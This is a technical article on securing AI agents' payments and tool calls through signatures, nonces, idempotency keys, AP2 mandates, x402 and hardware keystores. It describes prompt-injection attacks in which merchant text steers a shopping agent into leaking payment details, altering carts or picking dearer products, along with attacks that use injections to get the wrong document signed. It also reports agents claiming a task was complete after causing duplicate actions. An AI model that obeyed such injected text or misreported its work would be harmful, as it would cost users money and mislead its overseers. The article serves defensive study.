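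AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock* describes the short-term key as a presigned URL made with Signature Version 4, the same method that protects signed requests. The application creates this URL once and sends it as a key with many different calls, so the signature can't cover prompts written later. A thief can use the key like any other bearer key until it expires, which happens after 12 hours or when the login session behind it ends, whichever comes first. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*, the key works in only one region and has the permissions of whoever created it. A short-term key made by an administrator may therefore allow more within Bedrock than a new long-term key, which starts with limited permissions.

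| What the attacker copies | What they can do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI API key | Send any request that the key permits | Until the key stops working, for example because the developer revokes it |
| A long-term Bedrock key | Send new requests to Bedrock | Until it expires, if it ever does, or the developer deactivates it |
| A short-term Bedrock key | Send new requests to Bedrock in one region | Up to 12 hours |
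| One signed request to Bedrock | Repeat that request unchanged | 5 minutes, if AWS's general limit applies |

TLS protects all four on the network, so they mostly leak elsewhere. Developers leave keys in source code and commit it to a shared repository. A proxy that decrypts traffic can read every header, and so can anyone with access to its logs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* mentions attackers who read a token from a computer's memory or intercept it on the user's own machine. AWS keeps Bedrock keys out of CloudTrail, its audit log, according to AWS's *API keys reference*, but a customer's own software can still log them.

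Signing helps with some of these leaks. If the shop signs its calls, a proxy's log contains requests that expire within minutes, and the secret that signed them stays on the shop's server. Signing doesn't help when a repository leaks, because the signing secret leaks with it.

### Stolen session identifiers

Attackers could also steal session IDs in earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the shared standard for connecting models to tools. A server could give an application a session ID at the start of a session, and the application then sent it with each request. The protocol forbade servers to treat this ID as proof of identity. If a server did so anyway, it would accept anyone who had the ID as the original user.

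An earlier edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also describes how a stolen session ID could lead to prompt injection. Suppose several servers share a message queue sorted by session. The attacker sends a hostile message to one server under the stolen ID, and that server adds it to the queue. A second server collects the message and delivers it over a genuine connection to the victim's application, where the model may follow it.

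MCP's July 2026 version removed sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a server that needs to keep information between calls now gives the model a handle, such as a shopping basket ID, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The project considers this an improvement because the handle is visible to the model, which can use it with several tools.

An attacker can still do harm with a stolen handle if the server checks nothing else. Under the current guidance, servers therefore must not accept a handle as authentication. They should store each handle under the user's verified identity so that nobody else can use it.

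### Signed requests from agents

An agent also visits websites that have never issued it a key. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose a way for an agent to identify itself to these sites. In their design, Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator publishes a public key and the agent signs its web requests with the matching private key. The design builds on the signature standard described in the previous section, which allows a choice of which parts of a request to sign.

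A signature that covers only the minimum is tied to a website rather than a particular request, which makes it closer to a bearer key for that site than to a signed AWS request. Until it expires, anyone who copies it can attach it to a request to the same site with a different page address or body. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. If the shop's assistant fetched a courier's tracking page this way, someone with a copy of the request could visit the courier's site under the assistant's identity for up to a day.

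To reduce this risk, the draft advises agents to sign the method and address as well, and to include a nonce, though each website decides whether to reject repeated nonces. The body stays unprotected unless the agent signs a digest of it. Meunier and Major left the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and requiring it would make agents delay sending each body until they had hashed it. Their choice makes sense for reading a tracking page but not for paying a bill.

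Even a complete signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at a certain address. The draft leaves each website to decide whether to trust the agent and what to let it do. The August 2026 text is a working draft, so these details may change.

### Checking an OpenAI webhook

Some jobs take a model too long for the application to wait. Suppose the shop asks an OpenAI model to go through a month of complaints overnight. When the job finishes, OpenAI sends a notice, called a webhook, to a web address that the shop has registered. The shop is now the receiver, so it has to check the signature.

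OpenAI follows Standard Webhooks, a specification that several companies share. Each notice has three headers:

- `webhook-id` identifies the notice.
- `webhook-timestamp` gives the time of this attempt to deliver it.
- `webhook-signature` contains the signature.

The body of OpenAI's sample notice contains the event type and the ID of the finished response, but not the model's output. The shop's code fetches the output with its own API key.

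To sign the notice, OpenAI joins the identifier, the timestamp and the body with full stops and computes an HMAC:

signature = HMAC( secret, id.timestamp.body )

OpenAI gives the shop the secret when the shop registers its address. It advises keeping the secret in an environment variable, a setting stored outside the code, which keeps it out of the repository.

The shop has to run the same calculation on the exact bytes that arrived. Many web frameworks parse a JSON body automatically, and code that turns the parsed data back into JSON may produce `{"amount":40}` where the original had a space before the 40. The missing space changes the HMAC, so a genuine notice fails the check. The automation company Zapier warns against this in its developer guide, *Verify signatures*. OpenAI's JavaScript example reads the body as plain text for the same reason.

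Next, the shop compares the timestamp with its own clock. Svix, a company that delivers webhooks for other businesses, says that Standard Webhooks lets developers choose the permitted difference and that five minutes is the usual default.

The shop also has to store the identifier, which serves as the nonce, and should keep it for at least 72 hours. An attacker's copy of a notice would stop working after five minutes, but OpenAI keeps retrying for up to 72 hours if the shop doesn't confirm the notice within a few seconds. Each attempt has a new timestamp, so the shop can't safely delete the identifier when the first timestamp expires, as the payment service could with its nonces. Suppose the shop handles a notice at 2:00 but its confirmation gets lost, and OpenAI tries again at 2:10 with a new timestamp and a valid signature. If the shop deleted the identifier at 2:05, it will handle the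 notice twice.

OpenAI also warns that faults in its own systems occasionally produce duplicates, and it suggests using `webhook-id` to recognise them.

The shop can also lose a notice. OpenAI recommends confirming receipt quickly and leaving longer work to a background process. Once the shop has confirmed, OpenAI has no reason to send the notice again, so the shop should save it before confirming. GitHub lets customers request a missed webhook again, and according to its *Best practices for using webhooks*, the second copy has the original identifier. If a server recorded that identifier and then crashed before doing the work, it would reject the second copy as a duplicate.

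In 2026, the OpenClaw project issued a security advisory for its open-source agent because a replayed webhook from the chat program Nextcloud Talk could make the agent process the same message twice.

A notice that passes every check came from OpenAI, but the output it points to may still contain injected text. If one of the month's complaints contained planted instructions, the model may have copied them into its summary, and a second model that reads the summary could follow them. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends treating every output of a tool or model as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from an already vetted component.

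### When the agent repeats itself

A refund can also go out twice without an attacker, if the shop gets no reply and sends the request again. To prevent this, the shop sends the same identifier, called an idempotency key, with every attempt. The service issues the refund only once for each key and answers any repeat with the original result.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026), a researcher at Microsoft, tested how agents handle failed requests. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and ticketing, and made requests fail in various ways while a hidden ledger recorded what had actually happened. The study covers 25,930 runs and nine recent models.

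When a service had carried out a request and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, while two weaker models repeated it in 18%. The stronger models checked whether the action had gone through before trying again.

Checking before a retry didn't reliably prevent duplicates when the original request was slow instead of lost. The agent could check, find nothing and send the request again before the first one went through. The strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of these runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, the rate was 74%, since the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check. Li caused all these faults deliberately, so the percentages measure how often duplicates follow a fault, not how often agents pay twice in normal use.

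Li also proved that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests. Let T be the time an agent takes to complete the task if its first request never arrives, λ the delay before a completed action shows up when the agent checks, and δ the time the slow request takes to go through. The agent is certain to cause a duplicate if

δ > T + λ

Until a slow request becomes visible, the agent can't distinguish it from a lost one, so it must retry in both cases or in neither. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make an argument of the same form about approvals that an assistant can't verify.

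Waiting longer before checking helps if the developer knows how slow a request can be. When every slow request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait led to exactly one action in only 84% of runs.

Idempotency keys worked much better. In the original set-up, only the billing service and one social network accepted them. Li then let every action that would otherwise create a duplicate accept a key, and told the agents about the option. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate, across four models.

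| What went wrong | Few services accept keys | Every such action accepts a key |
|---|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service acted but reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request went through late | 61% | 9% |
| Only half of a batch went through | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents used the keys in 98% of runs without further prompting. The last row also matters for security, because an attacker can deliberately cause the same duplicate requests that the network caused here by accident. If the shop's signature covers the idempotency key, a replayed refund carries the same key as the original, and the payment service won't pay it again while it still stores that key.

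Some software libraries resend failed requests automatically, before any error reaches the model. In Li's tests, this cut the share of runs with exactly one action from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, so shop staff would have had no reason to look for a second refund.

Real tools often lack such keys. MCP lets developers mark a tool as safe to repeat, but only as a hint, and the NSA noted in May 2026 that the protocol doesn't enforce this property. The July version makes a separate key more important. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, an application that loses its connection before the answer arrives must send the request again under a new request ID. A server that compared only request IDs would treat the second refund request as new. Li wants MCP to add a standard idempotency key for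 tools that aren't safe to repeat. The NSA recommends that messages include an expiry time and data for detecting replays.

### Letting the model choose the key

A key protects the shop only if it stays the same on every attempt, and a model that writes its own tool calls could write a new key each time. In Li's tests, when slow requests led agents to try again, only two retries used a new key, and both caused duplicates. Another 432 retries reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. New keys may be rare because the model can normally find its first call, including the key, earlier in the conversation.

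An agent loses that record when it is rewound to an earlier point. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. It makes up a reference number and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and a malformed reply crashes it. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no memory of having paid, so it makes up a new reference number, and the bank pays Bob another $500.

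In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, all ten restored runs paid twice, while ten runs without a restore paid once each. This was a small test with one model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. But they also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, and for every one they found reports of problems such as repeated tool calls or changes that a rewind couldn't undo. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

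This isn't a replay in the strict sense, because the second payment is a new message, so a freshness check would not catch it.

The obvious fix is to have ordinary code choose the key. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from the action itself:

k = hash( agent, type of action, contents, time period )

A restored agent that requests the same payment in the same period gets the same key. But the key changes if the contents include a reason for the refund and the model words it differently the second time, or if the retry falls just after the period ends. Identical, legitimate actions for two customers within one period could also share a key, so that the service carries out only one of them. For the shop, a key built from the order number and the damaged item would be safer, because neither depends on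 the wording or timing of the call.

Zheng and colleagues propose a different remedy, which logs every irreversible call and has a language model compare new calls with the log after a restore. They had not yet tested it and acknowledge that an attacker might fool the model that compares the calls.

Rewinding an agent can also restore a permission it has already used. In another of their scenarios, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token as proof. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data, a request the manager never saw. A server that checked only the token's signature accepted the token again in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used tokens refused it every time. The list would not help if the employee redirected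 the agent before it first used the token. Only an approval that named the customer would prevent that deletion.

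## Signed prompts and signed payments, where the two attacks meet

A signature ties an approval to particular contents, so it seems like a remedy for injection too. If the staff member's instructions had a valid signature and the customer's email didn't, the assistant could act on the instructions and ignore the email. Some researchers have tried signing instructions inside the prompt, while payment protocols sign the purchase instead.

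### Tags inside the prompt

In *Signed-Prompt*, Suo (2024) replaces authorised users' sensitive commands with character strings that rarely occur in ordinary text. Software outside the model makes the replacement, and prompting or fine-tuning teaches the model to act on the string and treat the ordinary word as plain text. At the shop, a staff member's "refund" would reach the model as a string of odd letters, while "refund" in a customer's email would trigger nothing. Suo reported substantial resistance to several types of injection.

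Despite the name, Suo's string is closer to a bearer key than to the signature on the shop's refund request, which fits only one message. The string stands for the command alone, so anyone who saw it, perhaps because the model repeated part of its prompt in a reply, could put it in an email with any order number and amount. It would work until the shop changed it. Reusing it would combine the two attacks, since the attacker would be replaying a captured secret to inject an instruction.

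Most defences try to stop the model from following planted instructions. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has the model answer all the instructions and sorts the answers afterwards:

1. The application's code creates secret tags and adds them to the prompt. A written policy tells the model which tag belongs on answers to the user and which on answers to anyone else.
2. The model answers every instruction it finds and labels each answer.
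3. The code keeps the answer with the user's tag and discards the rest.

FATH did better than earlier defences that need no training on Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old. If the application makes new tags for each request, an attacker can't reuse a leaked tag in a later request. A fixed tag would have the same weakness as Suo's strings.

Both designs rely on the model's judgement, but at different points. In Signed-Prompt, the model checks whether a command has the right string, so a persuasive email might lead it to act on a command with no string. Code that checks an HMAC gives the same result however persuasive the message is. In FATH, code reliably checks whether two tags match. But the model assigns the tags to the answers, and if it puts the user's tag on the attacker's answer, the code accepts that answer.

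The shop's code could verify a real HMAC on the staff member's request before building the prompt. That would establish where the request came from, but the model would still receive it in the same sequence as the customer's email. None of these tags would help against a false report of a broken lamp, because the report contains no command to reject.

### How AP2 authorises a purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for agents that buy things on someone's behalf. In AP2, the signature covers what the agent is allowed to buy, not the prompt. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group.

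Suppose the shop lets its assistant order a replacement lamp from a supplier instead of refunding the customer. The assistant is the shopping agent, the supplier is the merchant, and the shop is the user. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the shop's payment details. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires a "trusted surface", a screen on which the user reviews and approves the purchase. Language models may handle communication for the other roles but not for the trusted surface. All the required checks must run in deterministic code.

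The approvals are mandates, signed records of what someone has authorised. Louck and colleagues describe three: an intent mandate for what the user wants, a cart mandate for the items and prices, and a payment mandate for the charge. Version 0.2 of the specification, released in April 2026, has two types, Checkout Mandates and Payment Mandates, each of which can be open or closed. An open Checkout Mandate sets out the user's conditions, much like the intent mandate, and a closed one approves a particular checkout, much like the cart mandate. An open Payment Mandate sets limits, and a closed one covers a single payment.

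If a staff member is there to approve the order, it goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant picks a lamp, and the supplier returns a signed checkout with the item and the price.
2. The assistant prepares a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, each containing a hash of that checkout.
3. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the staff member, who approves it, and both mandates are then signed.
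4. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The supplier compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, then takes the payment.
6. The supplier and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The shared hash holds the two mandates together. If J is the supplier's signed checkout and H is the hash function, both mandates contain

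c = H( J )

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Payment Mandate fails verification if someone attaches it to another checkout, because the hashes don't match.

The staff member can also approve conditions in advance and leave. The open mandates might allow one lamp, at most $45, from either of two suppliers. They also contain the assistant's public key, so nobody else can use them. When the assistant finds a suitable lamp, it signs the closed mandates with its private key. The supplier and the credential provider then check them against the staff member's conditions.

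### Containing a hijacked agent

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". It tells implementers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker, and relies on the conditions in the mandates to limit the damage. Under the mandate above, a hijacked assistant could buy a bad lamp for $45 from an approved supplier, but the verifiers' code would reject a $4,000 payment to a stranger, whatever the model had read.

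This is the same approach as the rules on tool calls described earlier, and it also protects only if someone has set the conditions. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with a person present left the conditions empty, which the software treats as imposing no limits. The sample agent for purchases without a person present set a list of permitted payees and a range of amounts.

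An attacker can also influence the conditions before anyone signs them. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. The merchant states in its terms that the payment may need headroom up to $80 and that the payee will be decided at checkout. The shopping agent copies both points into the open mandate. A second agent is supposed to catch such changes, but an update to its prompt has made it too lenient, and it accepts the merchant's explanation. The user sees the $80 ceiling described as headroom and approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

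Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, show clearly when no payee is named, and reject any maximum above the user's limit. Ordinary code can do all of this if it has the user's original limit in a form it can compare with the maximum. They ran the attack on a testbed they had built because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available.

A third gap concerns repeated use of a mandate. Suppose a hijacked assistant closes the same $45 mandate with both suppliers at once. Each purchase meets the conditions, but together they cost up to $90 for a single lamp. Under AP2, the shopping agent must not sign a second closed mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers, networks and payment processors "may" reject the overlap. AP2 therefore places the firm obligation on a party it treats as a potential attacker and makes enforcement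 optional for the parties better placed to do it.

Aviv and colleagues list mandate replay among 48 threats to version 0.2, even though that version added defences against it. They score it 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 where several agents could use one mandate at the same time, both in the medium range.

### The right mandate in the wrong place

Before version 0.2 came out, four eBay employees studied replay in AP2. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In same-context replay, someone submits a valid mandate to the same merchant again, as in the repeated $40 refund. In cross-context replay, someone submits a mandate meant for one task or merchant to another. An attacker might copy the mandate from a debugging log, but an agent that retries too eagerly can also cause same-context replay by accident.

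Their proposed verifier sits between the agent and the merchant. After checking the signature and the mandate's age, it checks a context hash:

C = SHA-256( task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope )

The signed mandate contains the hash C. The verifier recomputes the hash from the request, using the agent that actually sent it and the merchant about to receive it. If the assistant's mandate names supplier A but the request is going to supplier B, the hashes differ and the verifier rejects the request. If the hashes match, the verifier checks the mandate's single-use nonce, as the payment service does for refunds.

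Lan and colleagues simulated three attacks against four versions of the verifier. All four checked the signature and the expiry time.

| Added checks | Same-context replay | Cross-context replay | Redirect to another context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Nonce | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| Context hash | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

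The main result, that the baseline stopped 0% of attacks and the full verifier stopped 100%, follows almost entirely from the simulation's design. The attacks were repeated and redirected mandates with valid signatures, and the baseline had no nonce check or context check to detect them. Lan and colleagues say the baseline reflects AP2 as written at the time, so the simulation does illustrate a gap in what the specification required. It doesn't show how often real payment companies, which can add their own checks, would have let these attacks through.

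The middle rows are more useful because they show why a developer needs both checks. A nonce lets the verifier check only whether someone has used the mandate before. If an attacker diverts an unused mandate to supplier B, its nonce is still new. A context hash can't catch an exact copy sent to the same supplier, because the copy's context is correct.

The full verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second. In a breakdown of this time, checking the signature took 2.5 milliseconds. The baseline checks the signature too, so the two extra checks added about 1.2 milliseconds. At 100 requests a second, the three components take exactly 2.500, 0.200 and 1.000 milliseconds. These round figures may be simulation settings, and the merchant behind the verifier was a mock, so a real service would have to measure its own delay.

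Lan and colleagues say the verifier requires no change to AP2's mandate format. But each mandate must contain a signed context hash and a nonce, so mandate issuers would at least have to include them. The checkout hash in AP2 version 0.2 now provides some of the same protection by tying a payment to one merchant's signed offer.

They also acknowledge that their verifier can't detect when an injection has led an agent to obtain a valid mandate for the wrong purchase, because that mandate is new, unused and addressed to the right merchant.

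### Merchant text that changes the purchase

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested this weakness in January and found that text supplied with a product could change how an AP2 shopping agent ranked the available products. The evidence was thin because, according to Louck and colleagues, it came from ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, on one model.

In September, Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test on AP2's unmodified sample code. The user, the agent and the wallet were all honest, and the attacker was a merchant who controlled its own product descriptions.

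| What the merchant's text does | Model | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Tells the agent to change the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Makes a factual claim that favours a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

Only the second and third attacks lead to an unwanted purchase. The first is a privacy breach in which the agent obtains a label for someone else's card, such as its brand and last four digits. The third figure counts the agent's recommendations, so it measures how often the claim changed the agent's choice.

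The rates also come from attacks whose wording Louck and colleagues revised over three rounds against an agent with no added defence. The first attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and the second's from 14% to 34% to 56%. Success also depended on the model, and the factual claim worked only 23.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

That third attack is the hardest to defend against. A listing might say that the cheaper lamp has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. Because this is a claim rather than an instruction, training such as SecAlign, which teaches a model to reject planted instructions, doesn't apply. The attack succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models, and 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the merchant, suggest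 a third product, or decline to recommend an unfamiliar brand. All three companies have since released newer models, but the Opus 5 result suggests that developers can train a model to treat a seller's claim as something to verify.

Google's consumer assistant was also vulnerable, depending on how it received the text. It recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials where the researchers pasted the claim into the chat, but the more expensive one in all 12 where it read the same claim on a web page. It never recommended the more expensive product when the page didn't include the claim. Greshake and colleagues had seen a similar difference in Bing Chat three years earlier.

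Google accepted a report of the payment-method leak as a moderate-severity bug. The leak still worked on the current sample code when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Checking the cart against the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defence, A-VIP, with a separate control for each attack. For the payment-method lookup, A-VIP no longer lets the agent name a user. The agent supplies only its session, which the wallet uses to look up the account and return a single-use token tied to one cart and one merchant. They acknowledge that a simpler check, that the requested account belongs to the logged-in user, would also stop this leak. But that check would not stop another merchant from reusing the token.

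For the altered cart, A-VIP records each product and price when the merchant displays it. Before payment, ordinary code makes these comparisons:

- Every item in the cart was on display, at the same price and in the same currency.
- The quantity is no more than the user asked for.
- The total equals the sum of the lines.
- The payment goes to the merchant that displayed the product.

If the listing offers a lamp at $40 and the cart contains the lamp at $46 or adds a $6 warranty, the cart fails the comparison. These checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart that the team tried and rejected no unaltered ones. They don't interpret any text, so rewording the attack doesn't help the merchant.

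The same checks rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from the factual claim. Each contained a real product at its displayed price, and only the reason for choosing it was false. For these cases, A-VIP compares the product with the cheapest one that meets the request. If the agent has picked a more expensive product and the user set no budget, A-VIP asks the user to confirm. This flagged all 68 carts. It also flagged all 16 honest requests in which the more expensive product was right and the user had set no budget, but none of the eight in which the user had set one.

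Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection, but that seems to hold only for a tight budget. If the staff member allows $60 for a lamp, a false claim could lead the assistant to choose a $58 lamp over a $40 one, and a rule that accepts anything within the budget would raise no prompt. A-VIP also misses a bad product that is the cheapest on offer, and an unwanted accessory that the merchant bundles into a single item.

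The same experiments offer some support for AP2's reliance on limits. Louck and colleagues applied the conditions from AP2's second sample agent to purchases that false claims had corrupted on 27 models. The list of permitted payees blocked all 634 payments redirected to an attacker, and a price ceiling set at the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated charges. The ceiling missed all 597 unrequested add-ons because the total had not changed, so detecting them required the comparison with the listing.

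CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, could enforce a similar rule about payees and amounts. It would have the same difficulty with a false claim about stock, because the merchant is the normal source for that information.

### What an x402 signature leaves out

AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase that pays through x402, a system that Coinbase introduced in May 2025 for small automated payments. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, put its total at about 130 million transactions by May 2026. When an agent asks for a paid page, the seller's server replies with the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation:

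σ = Sign( payee, amount, nonce, expiry )

The signature covers the payment but not the request it pays for. The page's address is sent with the payment but isn't signed, so a buyer can sign a payment for one page and attach it to a request for another page at the same price from the same seller. Ling and colleagues trace this to the x402 specification, which leaves each software library to match payments to pages.

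Official libraries failed at the matching in different ways. The Python and TypeScript versions left out the check. The Java version compared the requested page with the unsigned address, which the buyer can change. The Go version relied on a facilitator, an outside service that verifies the signature and the buyer's balance but doesn't track the seller's requests.

The seller might lose little from a swap if each payment still bought only one page, unless the buyer shouldn't have had access to the second page. The seller loses more from duplicates. The blockchain rejects a second transfer with the same nonce, so the money moves only once. But the server may start preparing or delivering the page before the transfer is final, so several copies of a request can arrive together, pass verification, and each receive the page for one payment. Ling and colleagues found this race in software libraries,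 and later reports from working services independently supported the finding.

This is the same timing problem that the payment service's two servers had, except that here the seller is the victim and the goods, rather than the money, go out twice. A signature that also covered the page's address would prevent the swap. To prevent duplicate deliveries, the seller would have to mark the payment as used, in one atomic step, before delivering anything.

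### Keys the agent can use but not read

All these signatures depend on the private key staying secret. An agent can often read files on the computer where it runs, so an injection could make it send the key to the attacker. A hardware keystore prevents this by holding the key in a chip that signs data without releasing the key.

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested such a keystore in August as a tool for agents that sign documents and code changes, but did not test payments. They used injections in the style of the AgentDojo benchmark on three models that tend to follow planted instructions.

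| What the injection asks for | Attempts | Success without the added checks | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Sign another document before the real task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All attempts | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the key was in the keystore even without the added checks. The keystore protected the key but still signed the wrong documents because a hijacked agent's requests look the same as legitimate ones, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. In the third row, the unprotected key was an ordinary file, and the attack became impossible once that file no longer existed.

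A hash check stopped the wrong signatures. Before the agent reads anything, the operator registers the SHA-256 digest of the document to be signed. When the agent later asks for a signature, ordinary code compares the registered digest with that of the submitted document and refuses the request if they differ. The agent has no tool for changing the registered digest, so injected text can't use it to get a different document signed.

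A second safeguard, a language model that checked whether each request matched the user's instructions, was much less reliable. With the other checks off, it blocked every attempt to swap in a document with an unrelated name, but none of the 60 attempts where the substitute's name sounded like a later version of the right document. Sambrook and Sovio therefore don't rely on it for security, and keep it mainly to reduce the number of requests a person has to review.

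They suggest that the same method could protect payments by fixing the amount and recipient before an agent reads an invoice. For the shop's refund, a staff member could look up the order and register "order 1182, $40" before the assistant opens the email, so that no email could raise the amount. The refund would still be wrong if the lamp had arrived intact.

Often nobody can fix the contents in advance, for example when a staff member asks the assistant to deal with a whole inbox. Sambrook and Sovio's system then asks a person to approve each signature. In one test, the attack success rate fell to 0%, from 86.7% on one model and 100% on another. But nobody answered the approval requests, and the system treated silence as a refusal. The result shows that the requests reached the approval step, but not how many a busy person would have approved.

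The keystore's session protocol also rejected all 20 attempts to replay a used one-time key. This protects the connection between the agent and the keystore, but it does not protect a signed payment that has already left the keystore.

### Which check stops which attack

| Attack | What stops it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a signed payment | The signature, if it covers the changed part | A nonce alone |
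| Someone sends a used mandate to the same merchant again | A single-use nonce | The signature, the context hash |
| Someone sends an unused mandate to a different merchant | The context hash, or AP2's checkout hash | The signature alone, the nonce |
| A buyer uses an x402 payment for a different page | A signature that covers the page's address | x402's present signature |
| An email contains a command without the right tag | Signed-Prompt or FATH, if the model applies the tags correctly | A signature on the resulting payment |
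| A listing tells the agent to fetch another user's payment details | A lookup tied to the logged-in user | Checks on mandates, which come later |
| A listing tells the agent to alter the cart | Comparison with the displayed listing; limits on payee and price stop some cases | The signature, the nonce, the context hash |
| Injected text makes the agent request a signature on the wrong document | A hash registered beforehand | A hardware keystore alone |
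| A false claim leads the agent to a dearer product | A tight budget, or a confirmation that the user reads | The signature, the nonce, the context hash, comparison with the listing |
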